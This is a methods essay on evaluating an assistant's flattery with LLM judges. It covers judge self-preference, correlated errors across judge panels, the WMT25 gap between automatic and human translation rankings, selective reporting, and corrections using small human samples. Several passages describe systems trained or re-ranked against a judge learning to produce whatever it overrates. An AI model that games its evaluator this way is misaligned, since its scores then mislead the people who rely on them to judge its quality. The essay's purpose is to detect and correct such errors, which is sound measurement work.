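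*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the preregistered study of five judges and 4,000 contests, found that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's systems less than voters did. Compared with voters, GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but a strong one for Anthropic's. A team therefore can't assume that a judge favours its own company's systems, and must measure the bias before correcting for it.

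Excluding every contest that involves the judge's own company would avoid the problem, but in this study it would have removed 31 to 63 percent of the sample, depending on the judge. It would also not have corrected Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems.

Part of self-preference probably comes from familiar writing. Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference among blinded judges when models chose story ingredients instead of writing prose. Another model's writing can also be familiar to a judge, because developers often train new models on text from older ones. In the experiments in *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges favoured models that had been trained on the judge's own outputs or on those of a related model. A judge from a different company may therefore still favour the assistant, so the flattery team should check whether any of the assistant's training data came from the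 judge's model family.

Without human ratings, self-preference is hard to prove even when the scores look suspicious. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among systems that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself came first with 94.1 points out of 100, about two points ahead of the next system. A separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked it fourth.

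That fits self-preference, but other results in the report fit it less well. GPT-OSS-120B placed the top four within 0.6 points, so the order among them means little. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash translated without reasoning at length, it ranked fifth among similar systems when it was on the judging panel and sixth when GPT-OSS-120B judged. A judge that always favoured its own writing should have moved it up further. Bilingual readers could settle the question by scoring a sample from the top four.

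### Why three judges can be worth fewer than three

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy. Suppose three judges each get 200 of 1,000 pass-or-fail labels wrong, and the team takes the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The panel makes 104 errors, about half as many as a single judge.

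Now suppose that on 400 of the transcripts all three judges rely on the same cue, so they are either all right or all wrong. They get 20 percent of these wrong, or 80 transcripts. On the other 600 their errors are independent, and the majority gets 10.4 percent wrong, or about 62. The panel now makes about 142 errors.

| Errors in 1,000 transcripts | Independent judges | Overlapping judges |
|---|---|---|
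| One judge | 200 | 200 |
| Majority of three | 104 | 142 |
| All three wrong together | 8 | 85 |

The errors of any two of the overlapping judges have a correlation of 0.4. By the formula for equivalent votes, the three judges count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 1.7, independent judges. Each additional judge of the same kind adds less, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 independent judges.

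The bottom row matters most to a team that treats unanimity as proof. When the judges are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98 percent of the time. With the overlap, unanimous verdicts are more common, but they are right only 88 percent of the time.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since Kohli found an average of 0.39 among the nine leading models, which were together worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Just over half of these shared errors came from labelling a pair of statements as a contradiction when it wasn't one, so a tenth judge with the same tendency would not have corrected them.

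Asking one judge repeatedly is even worse. Yang and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3 model several times per item on a difficult benchmark, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. Its accuracy was 46.3 percent with one run, 47.5 percent with a majority vote of three, and 48.2 percent with a majority vote of five. The correlation between the errors of repeated runs was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. Panels that mixed model families also did less well than they would have if their errors had been independent.

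In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations once, and the Tencent judges scored them ten times. The standard deviation for each translation averaged 15.6 points across the annotators and 3.3 across the judges' repeated runs. *Hy-MT3* describes the judges as far more consistent than people, but the first figure includes disagreements between ten people, while the second measures only how closely the same judges repeat their own scores. Agreement with experts in the same test is a better comparison, and it is good evidence for the judges. They preferred the same translation as the experts in 59.9 percent of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators, even though the experts had based their scores on the annotators' scores.

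### When a mixed panel helps

A panel of judges can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. In the contest between models A and B, averaging the two judges gives A 57.5 percent of the wins, close to the 58 percent given by human raters. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long replies.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* shows that panels can also filter out a poor judge's mistakes. Human votes clearly favoured one system in each of 23 pairs. The table shows how often three cheap judges reached a clear conclusion about these pairs and how often those conclusions matched the voters'.

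| Who reached the conclusion | Clear conclusions, out of 23 | Matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 of the 23 comparisons undecided. Requiring two good judges to agree didn't help, because both were wrong about the same pair. A team without human votes couldn't tell these two cases apart, since it would see only that two judges agreed. A majority vote of all five judges in the study put 32 of the 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order, while the best single judges matched that order on 34. The clinical juries in Rwanda likewise added little to the best judge in English.

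Collecting more verdicts from the same judge can remove noise. Haiku and Flash-Lite usually needed only 25 verdicts to identify the system voters preferred, while human votes took 50 or more to give a stable answer for eight of the 23 pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Luna didn't reliably reach the voters' answer on 16 of the 23 pairs, because its bias didn't average out.

When model judges unanimously disagree with a person, the judges are not always wrong. The three cheap judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8 percent of contests where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. When twelve judges were unanimous in an Arena team analysis that the study describes, the voter agreed with them only 60.6 percent of the time. But each contest had only one user's vote, and that user may have had unusual taste or clicked carelessly.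 When the researchers combined the votes for each pair of systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Much of the apparent shared error was therefore probably noise in the votes.

A sensible panel for the flattery team would have two or three judges from different model families, each of which has matched human labels reasonably well on its own. The team should publish each judge's result as well as the average, and report how correlated the judges' errors are on the human-labelled transcripts.

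### What happens when a developer selects on the score

A developer can worsen the errors a judge acquired in training by using the judge to choose or improve the outputs it will later score, as in the search experiment by Dietz and colleagues. In machine translation, developers often do this through re-ranking, where a system writes several translations of a text, scores each one automatically and keeps the highest-scoring one.

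Suppose a system writes eight translations of each text and a judge scores them. The translations' true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top translation will score highest partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it. Its score will be about 10 points above the average of the eight, but its true quality will be only about 5 points above.

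Selection improves the translations by 5 points, but the judge's scores show a gain of 10. A second judge's scores would show a gain of about 5 points if its errors were independent of the first judge's, and about 7 if the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.4. With 100 translations to choose from, the gain in the first judge's scores rises to nearly 18 points and the real gain to about 9, so the overstatement grows from 5 points to about 9.

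Training a model against a judge can exploit the judge's errors more than re-ranking can, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, and so score well without its outputs being good.

### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The best public test of this problem comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition between systems. In August 2025 its organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which ranked the systems by automatic scores. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that re-rank their outputs and said that a human ranking would replace it. They had given a similar warning in 2024.

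For most languages, the automatic ranking combined five scores. Two came from model judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, using a prompt called GEMBA. The other three came from metrics trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers knew that some entrants had used GEMBA as a training signal, and hoped that combining different methods would reduce the effect on the ranking. They also acknowledged that the trained metrics' scores are often highly correlated, which makes the combination less protective than five independent scores would be.

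*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results three months later. Annotators marked errors in the translations and, for most language pairs, also scored each passage from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, had ranked first in the automatic evaluation on 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. Overall, people preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group on 14 pairs.

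The table gives each system's place among the machine systems that people evaluated, leaving out the human translations. Neighbouring places often aren't statistically different.

| Translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human | Gemini 2.5 Pro: automatic | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 12 (tied) | 8 | 3 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
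| English to Estonian | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| English to Russian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| English to Korean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| English to Chinese | 1 | 2 | 2 (tied) | 9 |

The automatic scores overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it was still a good system, except in Arabic. On the 15 language pairs where they had ranked it first, its median place among machine systems in the human evaluation was fourth, and it was the best of the smaller open systems on 10 pairs.

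Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain its fall. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding translations that scored well on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same GEMBA prompt with other judges. The developers had therefore not trained on the exact scores in the ranking, but changing the model behind the prompt was not enough to make the judge independent. Other systems that used metrics in training or re-ranking also lost places.

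This is not a controlled experiment, and the Arabic result has another likely cause. The task asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems wrote standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1, the best system, 77.0. The organisers point out that metrics that ignore the target language would probably miss the use of standard Arabic, even in a system that nobody had tuned to those metrics.

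The separate scores for Arabic show that the two kinds of automatic scorer failed to different degrees. All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first or joint first. GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, ranked it seventh, and its top five systems were the same five that people scored highest. However, GPT-4.1's scores did not reflect how bad the other systems were. It gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 points and DeepSeek-V3 75.7, while people gave them 3.2 and 56.8.

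One judge's rankings are not enough to diagnose self-preference. For translations into Czech, GPT-4.1 ranked its own output second, while people ranked it sixth among the machine systems. Command A, a judge from another company, ranked GPT-4.1's translations first. Since both judges overrated the same system, self-preference is not the best explanation for GPT-4.1's ranking. Command A also underrated its own translations into Arabic, ranking them eighth when people ranked them second.

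The human ranking has faults too. On a set of passages that every annotator scored, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, and the paper lists a single annotator for Czech. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found nonexistent words that annotators had not marked. Some annotators had also penalised translations merely for using the Latin alphabet, giving them scores from 10 to 90. The researcher rescored 40 documents in nine translations, and Gemini still ranked first, with Shy-hunyuan-MT close behind. The human ranking is a better guide than the automatic one, but small differences within it deserve little weight.

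### What changed in 2026

For the next competition, WMT (2026) planned to drop the preliminary automatic ranking and stop using automatic scores to decide which systems people would evaluate. People would instead rate every submission except obviously broken ones, with a sampling method that directs their effort to where it is most useful.

An automatic filter can keep people from discovering its mistakes. At WMT25, people evaluated about 18 systems per language pair, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. If the filter had removed an excellent system with an unusual style, nobody would have found out.

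Model judges now score translations better than the metrics they are replacing. *Hy-MT3* quotes results from WMT26's separate contest for automatic scorers, which measures how closely they match people's comparisons between systems, with 1 as a perfect match. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924. The trained metric COMET22 reached 0.862, and CometKiwi22, which doesn't use a reference translation, reached 0.724. chrF, a simple formula that counts the character sequences shared with a reference translation, did better than both at 0.890. Perhaps developers have tuned their systems so heavily to the trained metrics that those metrics are now less reliable than chrF, but these results don't test that explanation.

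Judges that agree better with people are also more useful for re-ranking, so developers now tune to these judges instead. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated every text eight times. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the translations in pairs and chose a winner.

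Wu and colleagues first tested possible judges on human scores from WMT25. For each text, a judge had to pick the best of eight translations. Random guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 36 percent of the Russian texts, while no trained metric with a reported figure exceeded 17.5 percent. On the Chinese texts the gap was small, 20 percent compared with 18 percent. Re-ranking with this judge should therefore produce some real improvement, at least in Russian.

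The final step compares the best translation by Gemini with the best by GPT-5.4, and the judge is again Gemini. The WMT25 data predate both models, so the test could not show whether the judge would favour Gemini's translations. A judge from a third company would have been a safer choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash would also be a poor choice for scoring the finished system, because it has already selected every output.

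The flattery team should set aside one judge, with a different model and prompt, and not use it for any development decision, including when to stop training. The team should then have people read a random sample of the final assistant's replies. A second judge can reveal part of the exaggeration, but only people can show whether the replies have become less flattering to readers.

### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

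Researchers can also use scores to choose which result to report, without changing any model. Suppose the flattery team tries five judges, three prompts and four cut-offs, so that it can calculate 60 results from the same transcripts. If it reports only the clearest one, readers will see a single blinded analysis and can't know about the other 59.

Trying even five judges raises the chance of a false finding. If the training had no effect, and each judge independently had a 5 percent chance of showing a significant one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Judges share errors, so the real chance from trying five judges is probably lower, but trying new prompts and cut-offs raises it again. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who expects an improvement may see a disappointing result as a sign that the prompt needs work, and stop revising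 once the expected result appears.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. The errors included effects that the human labels didn't support, missed effects, and effects in the wrong direction or of the wrong size.

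The figures cover a range of reasonable choices and don't measure how often researchers deliberately pick a favourable one. But Baumann and colleagues also found that, with a few models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could easily present almost any result as statistically significant. More accurate models reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and the risk was lower for large effects than for those near the threshold for significance. For the flattery team, a fall from 40 to 10 percent would probably survive a change of prompt, while a fall from 14 to 12 percent might not.

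A paper can also validate one judge and report the results of another. *Hy-MT3* introduces a scoring method called TransRubric and shows that, when run on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it slightly outperformed every official entry in the WMT26 contest for automatic scorers. But the report's main translation results come from TransRubric running on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it compared with human annotators only in Chinese and English. The translation models handle 102 languages, so most of the results are for languages in which the report did not check the judge against people.

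The remedy is to fix the judge in advance. The team should choose it by how well it matches human labels on a separate set of transcripts, before anyone sees how the old and new assistants compare. It should then write down the following:

- the exact model version, settings and full prompt
- the cut-off for counting a reply as flattering
- what to do with ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts
- a backup judge, in case the provider withdraws the first one
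- any other judges it will run, with a promise to report them all

A dated public registration makes this record hard to change unnoticed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, for example, the researchers froze the prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts used in the results. They later dropped one of the six planned judges because they decided not to open another hosting account, but they had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges. They also changed the rule for majority votes, which did not affect any of their hypotheses. They disclosed both changes.

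Dropping the judge could have mattered more. The comparisons between companies were planned with four cheap judges but ended up with three. The whole benefit of combining them came from filtering out one bad judge, so a fourth could have made that benefit larger or smaller. Readers can account for this only because the registration lists the missing judge.

The team can still depart from its plan. If someone notices after scoring that the judge counts every thank-you as flattery, the team should fix the prompt and rescore all the transcripts. It should publish the planned result beside the new one and explain why it changed the prompt. If only one of the results shows that flattery fell, the team should test the new prompt on fresh transcripts before basing its main claim on it.

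## Correcting judge scores with a small human sample

The flattery team runs its judge on all 10,000 transcripts, and the judge flags 15 percent of them. The team can't yet treat this as the rate of flattery, because the judge misses some cases and raises false alarms. It can estimate these errors from a calibration sample, the items that both humans and the judge have scored. The team already has a calibration sample of 200 transcripts. Humans flagged 20 of them and the judge flagged 24, including 12 that humans also flagged.

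Statisticians use such a sample in two main ways. Here, one gives 15.6 percent and the other 13 percent, so the team needs to understand both before reporting a figure.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

In the sample, the judge's sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.933. If a share θ of all transcripts is flattering, the judge should flag 60 percent of that share and 6.7 percent of the rest:

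flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the sensitivity-specificity correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.150 + 0.933 − 1) / (0.600 + 0.933 − 1) = 0.083 / 0.533 ≈ 15.6 percent.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. It fails if the judge guesses at random, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give impossible answers, such as −3 percent if the judge had flagged only 5 percent of the transcripts. In that case, the judge's specificity on the full set would have to be higher than the sample suggested.

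### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label in the sample. If "flattered" counts as 1 and "did not flatter" as 0, the human labels in the sample add up to 20 and the judge's to 24. The average difference is (20 − 24) / 200, or −2 percentage points. Adding that to the judge's average of 15 percent on the large set gives an estimate of 13 percent.

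In any set of transcripts, the average human label equals the average judge label plus the average difference (human minus judge). The team can measure the judge's average on all 10,000 transcripts and needs human labels only to estimate the difference. The method also works for scores from 1 to 10, where sensitivity and specificity don't apply.

### Why the two answers differ

In the human-rated sample, the judge's 8 misses lower its flag rate by 4 points and its 12 false alarms raise it by 6, so the rate is 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 2 points from the judge's raw 15 percent on the full set, giving an estimate of 13 percent.

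The sensitivity-specificity correction instead keeps the judge's error rates fixed, so the net error depends on how common flattery is. If 15.6 percent of transcripts are flattering, the judge misses 40 percent of them, which lowers the raw rate by 6.2 points. False alarms on the rest raise it by 5.6 points, leaving it 0.6 points too low. For this judge, misses and false alarms cancel when the true rate is 14.3 percent.

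Both methods add a multiple of the same 3 points, the amount by which the judge's rate on the full set exceeds its rate in the sample, to the human rate of 10 percent. Their results differ only because the multiples differ. If the judge had flagged 12 percent of the full set, as it did in the sample, both methods would have given 10 percent, the same as the human labels alone.

| Method | Multiple of the 3 points | Estimate | Standard error |
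|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.45 | 11.3% | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1 | 13.0% | 2.3 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.875 | 15.6% | 4.4 points |

*PPI++* (2023) introduced the tuned version, which puts an adjustable weight on the judge's scores. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method. For pass-or-fail labels, the best weight is the amount by which an extra flag raises the expected number of flattering transcripts. In the sample, 50 percent of flagged transcripts were flattering (12 of 24), compared with 4.5 percent of unflagged ones (8 of 176), so that amount is 0.50 − 0.045, or about 0.45. The untuned method counts each extra flag as a whole case, which is too much for a judge whose flags are wrong half the time.

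### How precise each estimate is

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance. For the 200 human labels alone, it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

For the untuned method, the human label minus the judge's is 1 on 8 transcripts, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 180. The variance of these differences is 20/200 − 0.02² = 0.0996. Adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 judge scores gives

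√(0.0996 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 10,000) = 0.023.

The team would have done better to ignore the judge than to use it this way. The tuned method multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − *R*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*), where *R* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, *n* is 200 and *N* is 10,000. Here *R*² is 0.24, so the standard error is

√(0.00045 × 0.76) = 0.019.

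The team would need 200 / 0.76, or about 263, human labels to get the same precision without the judge. The judge's 10,000 scores therefore save the team roughly 60 human labels, or three hours of reading at three minutes per transcript.

The sensitivity-specificity correction has the largest standard error because it divides by 0.533, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator. The sensitivity estimate is also based on only 20 transcripts. The 95 percent interval for the flattery rate, calculated with the method Lee and colleagues recommend, is about 7.5 to 24.9 percent. If the team had treated the judge's labels as correct, it would have reported 14.3 to 15.7 percent. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals like this almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

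*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ranking holds generally for large random samples with pass-or-fail labels. The untuned prediction-powered estimate is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect, and no method can be more precise than the tuned estimate without further assumptions.

They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 contests per pair. They used a random 10 percent of the votes as the calibration sample and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90 percent intervals for a win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity-specificity correction, which is too wide to be much use.

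Even with tuning, the judges probably saved no human labels. Each calibration sample had 41 to 49 votes, and by the standard formula that many human votes would give an interval about 25 points wide without a judge. The judges were also poor. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1. The correction was still far better than using raw judge scores, whose intervals for some pairs never contained the true win rate.

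### Which correction to use

Which estimate to report depends on how the team picked the 200 transcripts. If it drew them at random from the 10,000, the gap between 12 and 15 percent is due to chance. The judge's flag rate in a random sample of 200 would typically differ from its rate in the full set by about 2.5 points. All the methods then estimate the same number, so the team should report the most precise estimate, which is the tuned one of 11.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 15 percent.

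If the 200 instead came from somewhere else, such as an earlier batch in which users asked for less feedback on their work, flattery may really be more common in the new transcripts, and the higher flag rate would be evidence of that. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both batches, and the true rate rose from 10 to 15.6 percent. Only the sensitivity-specificity correction would give the new rate. The tuned method would give 11.3 percent and the untuned method 13 percent, because both partly rely on the old sample being representative of the new transcripts.

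Lee and colleagues make this argument for their method. In their simulations, the true accuracy was 50 percent in the data they wanted to score and between 25 and 75 percent in the calibration sample. Of the methods they compared, only the sensitivity-specificity correction stayed accurate throughout.

But the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, and real batches may differ in more than the amount of flattery. If the new batch has longer replies or subtler praise, the judge's sensitivity may fall, in which case no method in the table will give a correct estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long replies when length affects the judge. It is safer to label a fresh random sample from the new batch, and the team can then use the tuned method.

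### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Running the judge on more transcripts would hardly help the flattery team. Increasing the number of judge scores from 10,000 to a million would make its 200 human labels worth 264 instead of 262. The saving depends almost entirely on *R*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. With unlimited judge scores, *n* human labels are worth *n* / (1 − *R*²).

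Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that *R*² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. A team would then need at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, however many transcripts the judge scores. The result has several conditions:

- Human labels are pass or fail, and the team takes them from a random sample.
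- The method is unbiased, so it gives the right answer on average whatever mistakes the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gets a pass.

The flattery team is exactly at the boundary, because its judge agrees with people on 90 percent of transcripts and the assistant avoids flattery in 90 percent. Under the limit, 200 labels could therefore be worth at most 400, and the actual figure is 262.

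Comparing these two percentages makes more sense for maths questions, where a judge that can't solve a problem will struggle to mark it, than for flattery, where spotting it and avoiding it are different tasks. The comparison matters most for new models, which are often better than any judge available. If a judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, so a judge with half as many errors could at best make each human label as useful as four.

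Dorner and colleagues calculated how far a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the reduction was less than half for all six models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it was also usually less than half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model being evaluated. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. The models are now old, and newer ones could change the measured correlations, but the limit is a mathematical result that applies to any judge.

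High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that a team will need fewer human labels. Suppose 10 percent of transcripts are flattering and the judge flags a random 10 percent. It agrees with people 82 percent of the time and its overall rate is correct, but its labels carry no information about which transcripts are flattering. The team couldn't know that the rate was right without collecting the same human labels it would have needed with no judge.

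*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a real case in which model judges stood in for workers' ratings of AI output. In the median case, estimates that combined judge scores with a partial set of workers' ratings varied exactly as much as estimates from the ratings alone. The combined estimates also had wider confidence intervals at every labelling budget tested.

A more accurate judge can save much more labeling. If the flattery judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, it would agree with people on 98.6 percent of transcripts, and the 200 labels would be as useful as about 1,200 without a judge. The limit doesn't apply here because this judge would make far fewer mistakes than the assistant does. The team could therefore gain more from improving the rubric than from collecting a few dozen more labels, as long as it then tests the improved judge on newly labeled transcripts.

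### Why each model needs its own sample

The limit applies separately to every model a team tests, so a study of ten models needs ten sets of human labels. The team could instead measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them, but only if those rates are the same for every model.

Suppose the old and new assistants both flatter in 10 percent of transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 for both. Its specificity is 0.933 for the old assistant but 0.98 for the new one, perhaps because the new assistant no longer uses the friendly stock phrases that cause false alarms.

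| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flattery the judge finds | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| False alarms | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Judge's flag rate | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with the old assistant's error rates | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The raw scores show flattery falling by a third even though it hasn't changed. With 5,000 transcripts per assistant, the gap of 4.2 points is about seven standard errors, so it would be highly significant on any ordinary test.

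Correcting both assistants' scores with the judge's error rates on the old assistant makes the comparison worse. The formula divides the false gap by 0.533, so the apparent fall grows from 4.2 to 7.9 points. Prediction-powered inference with a shared sample subtracts the same 2 points from both rates, which leaves the gap at 4.2.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that epidemiologists have known about this problem since the 1950s. The difference between the two groups' signed errors distorts a comparison, and here those errors are +2.0 and −2.2 points. Dorner and colleagues show that even if a judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time on each of two models, its scores are certain to rank them correctly only when their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

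*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
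|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered and tuned, separate samples | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models widened its lead and made the result look reliable. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large as a judge, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma 3's, barely above the 1.0 expected from guessing.

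Only the tuned method with separate samples found the right winner, and it overstated the lead by about 9 or 10 points. With a judge this poor, the method relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, so an unlucky sample may explain much of the error.

Sharing one human sample between two models is risky even when a test finds no significant difference in a judge's error rates between them. In Fiedler's results for maths questions, the true difference between the two models was 0.3 points, and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The tuned method with separate samples gave differences of less than 1 point, with intervals that included the true difference.

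The flattery team's test would be even weaker because it would have only about ten flattering transcripts per assistant. The team should therefore collect a separate random sample of human labels for each assistant, and for each of any other conditions it compares, such as two system prompts or two languages.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student who wants to know whether a "plain writing" mode improves a chatbot's answers. The judge favors longer answers, and plain answers are shorter. Its scores show no difference between the modes. The student then labels 15 random answers from each mode, without knowing which mode produced them, and uses the labels to correct the comparison. The student doesn't need to remove the judge's bias, because the labels show how it errs in each mode.

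Fifteen labels per condition may be enough to detect a large difference on a numerical scale, but not to measure a rare behaviour, because a sample that small may contain no cases of it.

### Planning how many labels to collect

Before anyone starts reading, the flattery team should decide how small a difference it needs to detect, then work out how many human labels that requires. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for this. Its rule of thumb is that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about *R*², which is 24 percent for the flattery judge.

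Suppose the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 14 to 6 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 217 human labels per assistant without the judge. It would need about 165 if it also used the judge's scores on 5,000 transcripts from each assistant, along with the sensitivity and specificity estimated from the sample. Detecting a fall from 14 to 12 percent would take about 4,400 human labels per assistant without the judge, and using the judge would reduce that by roughly a quarter at best. The team would do better to admit that it can't measure so small a change with this judge.

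Replaying the same user messages to both assistants may reduce the number, because part of the variation between transcripts comes from the users. The saving then depends on how well the judge tracks the difference between the two replies to each message. A judge can be good at this and mediocre at labelling single replies, or the reverse, so the team would need to measure it in a pilot study with paired replies.

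In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human labels a team needs to reach a given precision. To match the precision of 200 human labels when *R*² is 0.70, a team with 2,000 judge scores needs 65 human labels, and it would need at least 60 however many judge scores it had. When *R*² is only 0.1, adding judge scores barely helps. To match the precision of 100 human labels, a team needs 95 human labels with 200 judge scores and 92 with 400.

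The value of *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If it does, the team will collect too few labels and get a less precise answer than planned. Kim advises using a deliberately low value, or repeating the calculation over a plausible range.

### Which items to send to people

A simple random sample is the safest choice, but the team can get slightly more from its labels by sending people more of the items that the judge predicts worst. In one of Kim's examples, a study has 500 items of a kind the judge predicts well (*R*² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts badly (*R*² = 0.3). To match the precision of 200 human labels, the best plan uses 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101. Sending people 150 items from the first group raises the total to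 195.

Uneven sampling usually saves few labels. In the cases Kim tried, it saved up to 12.9 percent when the judge was very good on one group and very poor on the other, and barely 2 percent when the gap was moderate.

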